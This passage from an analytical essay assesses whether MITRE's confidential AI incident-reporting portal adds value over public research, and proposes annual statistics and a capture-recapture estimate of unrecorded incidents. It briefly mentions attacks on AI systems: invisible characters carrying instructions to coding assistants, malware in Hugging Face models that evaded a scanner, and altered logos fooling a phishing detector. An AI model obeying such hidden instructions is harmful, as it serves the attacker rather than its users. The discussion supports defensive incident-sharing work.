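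In its report, MITRE says that the malicious add-on reached over 4,000 downloads within an hour. O'Reilly had exploited a weakness in the registry to make the add-on look trustworthy, so most of those downloads were probably not from real users. In the ATLAS data file, MITRE instead says that 16 users downloaded and ran the add-on in its first eight hours. This figure is a better measure of how many people an attacker could have reached in that time.

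### What public analysis can replace

For flaws in widely available software, public research seems to be providing much of the information that MITRE expected from confidential reports. Anyone can install OpenClaw and attack their own copy. Researchers don't need a victim's permission to publish the results, MITRE doesn't need to anonymize anything, and every user can read the warning, including those outside MITRE's trusted community.

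Public research can also lead to fixes that outsiders can trace. ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face containing malware that the site's scanner had missed. The scanner could only check files it could read in full, and the attackers had apparently damaged these files on purpose. The malware still ran when someone loaded a model, before the loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner. After Pillar Security showed that invisible characters could carry instructions to coding assistants, GitHub began warning users about hidden text in files. There is no public example of a report to the portal leading to such a fix.

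Researchers can't do the same for attacks on private systems. Nobody outside a bank can install its chatbot, search its logs or learn that an attacker tried a new attack on it last week. The altered logos in the phishing detector became public only because people with access to the logs decided to publish. Public demonstrations also don't show how often attackers use a technique, since researchers choose attacks that are new or striking. An organization that can afford only one defense may care more about an ordinary attack that happens every day.

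At the end of the OpenClaw report, MITRE invited readers to propose public case studies through ATLAS and to report ongoing incidents through the incident-sharing site, so it evidently still saw a need for both. The invitation came more than six months after the last dated evidence that the form worked. It shows that MITRE was still directing people to the portal in February 2026, but not that anyone was handling the reports.

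### Benefits without a public trace

A defender of the initiative could reply that its members should judge it, because outsiders aren't meant to see the benefits of a confidential scheme. If a report from one bank led another to fix its chatbot, both banks would have good reason to say nothing. In its 2023 fact sheet, MITRE distinguished the public case studies in ATLAS from protected or anonymized reporting within its community. Confidential reports may therefore have been useful without becoming case studies.

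The ATLAS counts alone don't show whether the portal is useful, because members may benefit privately. But the only evidence for these benefits is MITRE's description of the scheme, which shows only that they are possible. No member has said, even in general terms, that a report from the portal led it to change something, though it could say so without revealing who was attacked or how.

MITRE could also show some benefit from the initiative in ATLAS without publishing an incident. ATLAS gives each technique one of three maturity labels: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A confidential report could justify changing a label from "demonstrated" to "realized", which would show the public that the threat was real without naming the victim. MITRE hasn't announced any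 change made for this reason.

Full case studies don't have to name the victim either. MITRE describes the target in the phishing case only as a commercial detector, and the target in iProov's case only as a mobile authentication service. With the submitter's consent, it could publish a confidential report in the same way and leave out the submitter's name too.

The portal's design may also have influenced later reporting formats. The best evidence is FLARE-AI, the multi-recipient reporting tool that MITRE helped develop. Its developers studied MITRE's form but may have learned partly what to avoid, since their tool has far fewer required fields and doesn't produce a STIX bundle. The ISO draft refers to ATLAS, but ATLAS is older than the portal. ETSI took nearly all the fields of its incident record from the OECD. MITRE's experience probably helped with at least one later tool, but there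 is little sign that others adopted its format. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation still saw no widely adopted framework for confidential sharing.

### Figures that would allow a judgement

MITRE could settle much of this by publishing five statistics each year. It could do this without describing any incident, and it could give ranges if exact numbers seemed too revealing.

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
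|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Whether organizations use the portal | Some may send old test results to gain admission |
| Organizations that reported more than once | Whether they still report after being admitted | A security vendor may report often on behalf of its customers |
| Share of incidents absent from public databases | What the portal adds to public knowledge | MITRE may fail to recognize an incident in a news story |
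| Days from submission to distribution | Whether warnings arrive while they are still useful | A good average can hide a long delay for an urgent report |
| Fixes that receivers made | Whether the reports improve defenses | Some receivers may have planned the same fix anyway |

MITRE should report attacks, accidents and exercises separately, because a combined total would not show how many reports were attacks and how many were red-team exercises.

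In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE published its analysis six to 15 days after the findings. That is a rough standard for how quickly confidential warnings should go out, since one that took a month would be slower than MITRE's public work.

Fixes are the most important result and the hardest to count. MITRE could ask each organization that receives a report whether it had the weakness and whether it changed anything because of the report. If 20 organizations received a warning about a chatbot's lookup tool, six found the same fault in their own systems, and five repaired it, MITRE could publish those three numbers without naming anyone. They would be better evidence of success than a count of new techniques in ATLAS.

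### Estimating how many incidents exist

If the portal has collected enough reports, MITRE could also use them to estimate how many incidents go unrecorded. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method can be applied to two lists of incidents by checking how many incidents on one list also appear on the other.

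Suppose that MITRE has 40 confidential incidents, that the public databases have 200 of the same kind from the same period, and that ten are on both lists. The public databases then contain ten of MITRE's 40, or 25%. If they also contain 25% of all incidents, there must be 200 / 0.25 = 800 in total. The general formula is

total = (confidential incidents × public incidents) / incidents on both lists

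which here gives 40 × 200 / 10 = 800. The two lists together contain 230 different incidents, so about 570 would be on neither. If 20 incidents were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 40 × 200 / 20 = 400. A larger overlap means a smaller total, because it suggests that the public databases are already catching a larger share of what happens.

The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. Companies choose what to report, so this is doubtful. Imagine that there really are 800 incidents, of which customers notice 200. The public databases contain 140 of those and 60 of the other 600. What MITRE would estimate depends on which 40 incidents companies send it:

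| Incidents that companies report to MITRE | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that customers noticed and 30 that they didn't | 7 + 3 = 10 | 800 |
| 40 that customers didn't notice | 4 | 2,000 |
| 40 that customers noticed | 28 | About 286 |

The true number is 800 in every row. The first estimate is right because companies report both kinds of incident at the same rate. In the second row, they use the confidential channel for incidents they have kept quiet, so the overlap is small and the estimate is much too high. In the third row, they report only what is likely to become public anyway, so the estimate is much too low.

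MITRE's estimate would probably be too high, because a promise of confidentiality appeals most to companies with incidents they don't want made public. But a security vendor might report an attack to MITRE and then write about it on its blog, which would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Nobody could correct for these effects without knowing how strong each one is.

Matching the lists would also be difficult. If analysts recognized only five of the ten shared incidents, the estimate would double to 1,600. Only MITRE could do the matching properly, because outsiders don't have the original reports. With so small an overlap, chance would also affect the estimate. An overlap of seven would give about 1,140 incidents, and an overlap of 13 about 615.

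The share of reports missing from public databases is more dependable because it doesn't require the lists to be independent. In the first example, it is 30 of 40, or 75%. It would show how much MITRE's members could learn from the portal that they couldn't find in a public database, but it can't show how many incidents exist.
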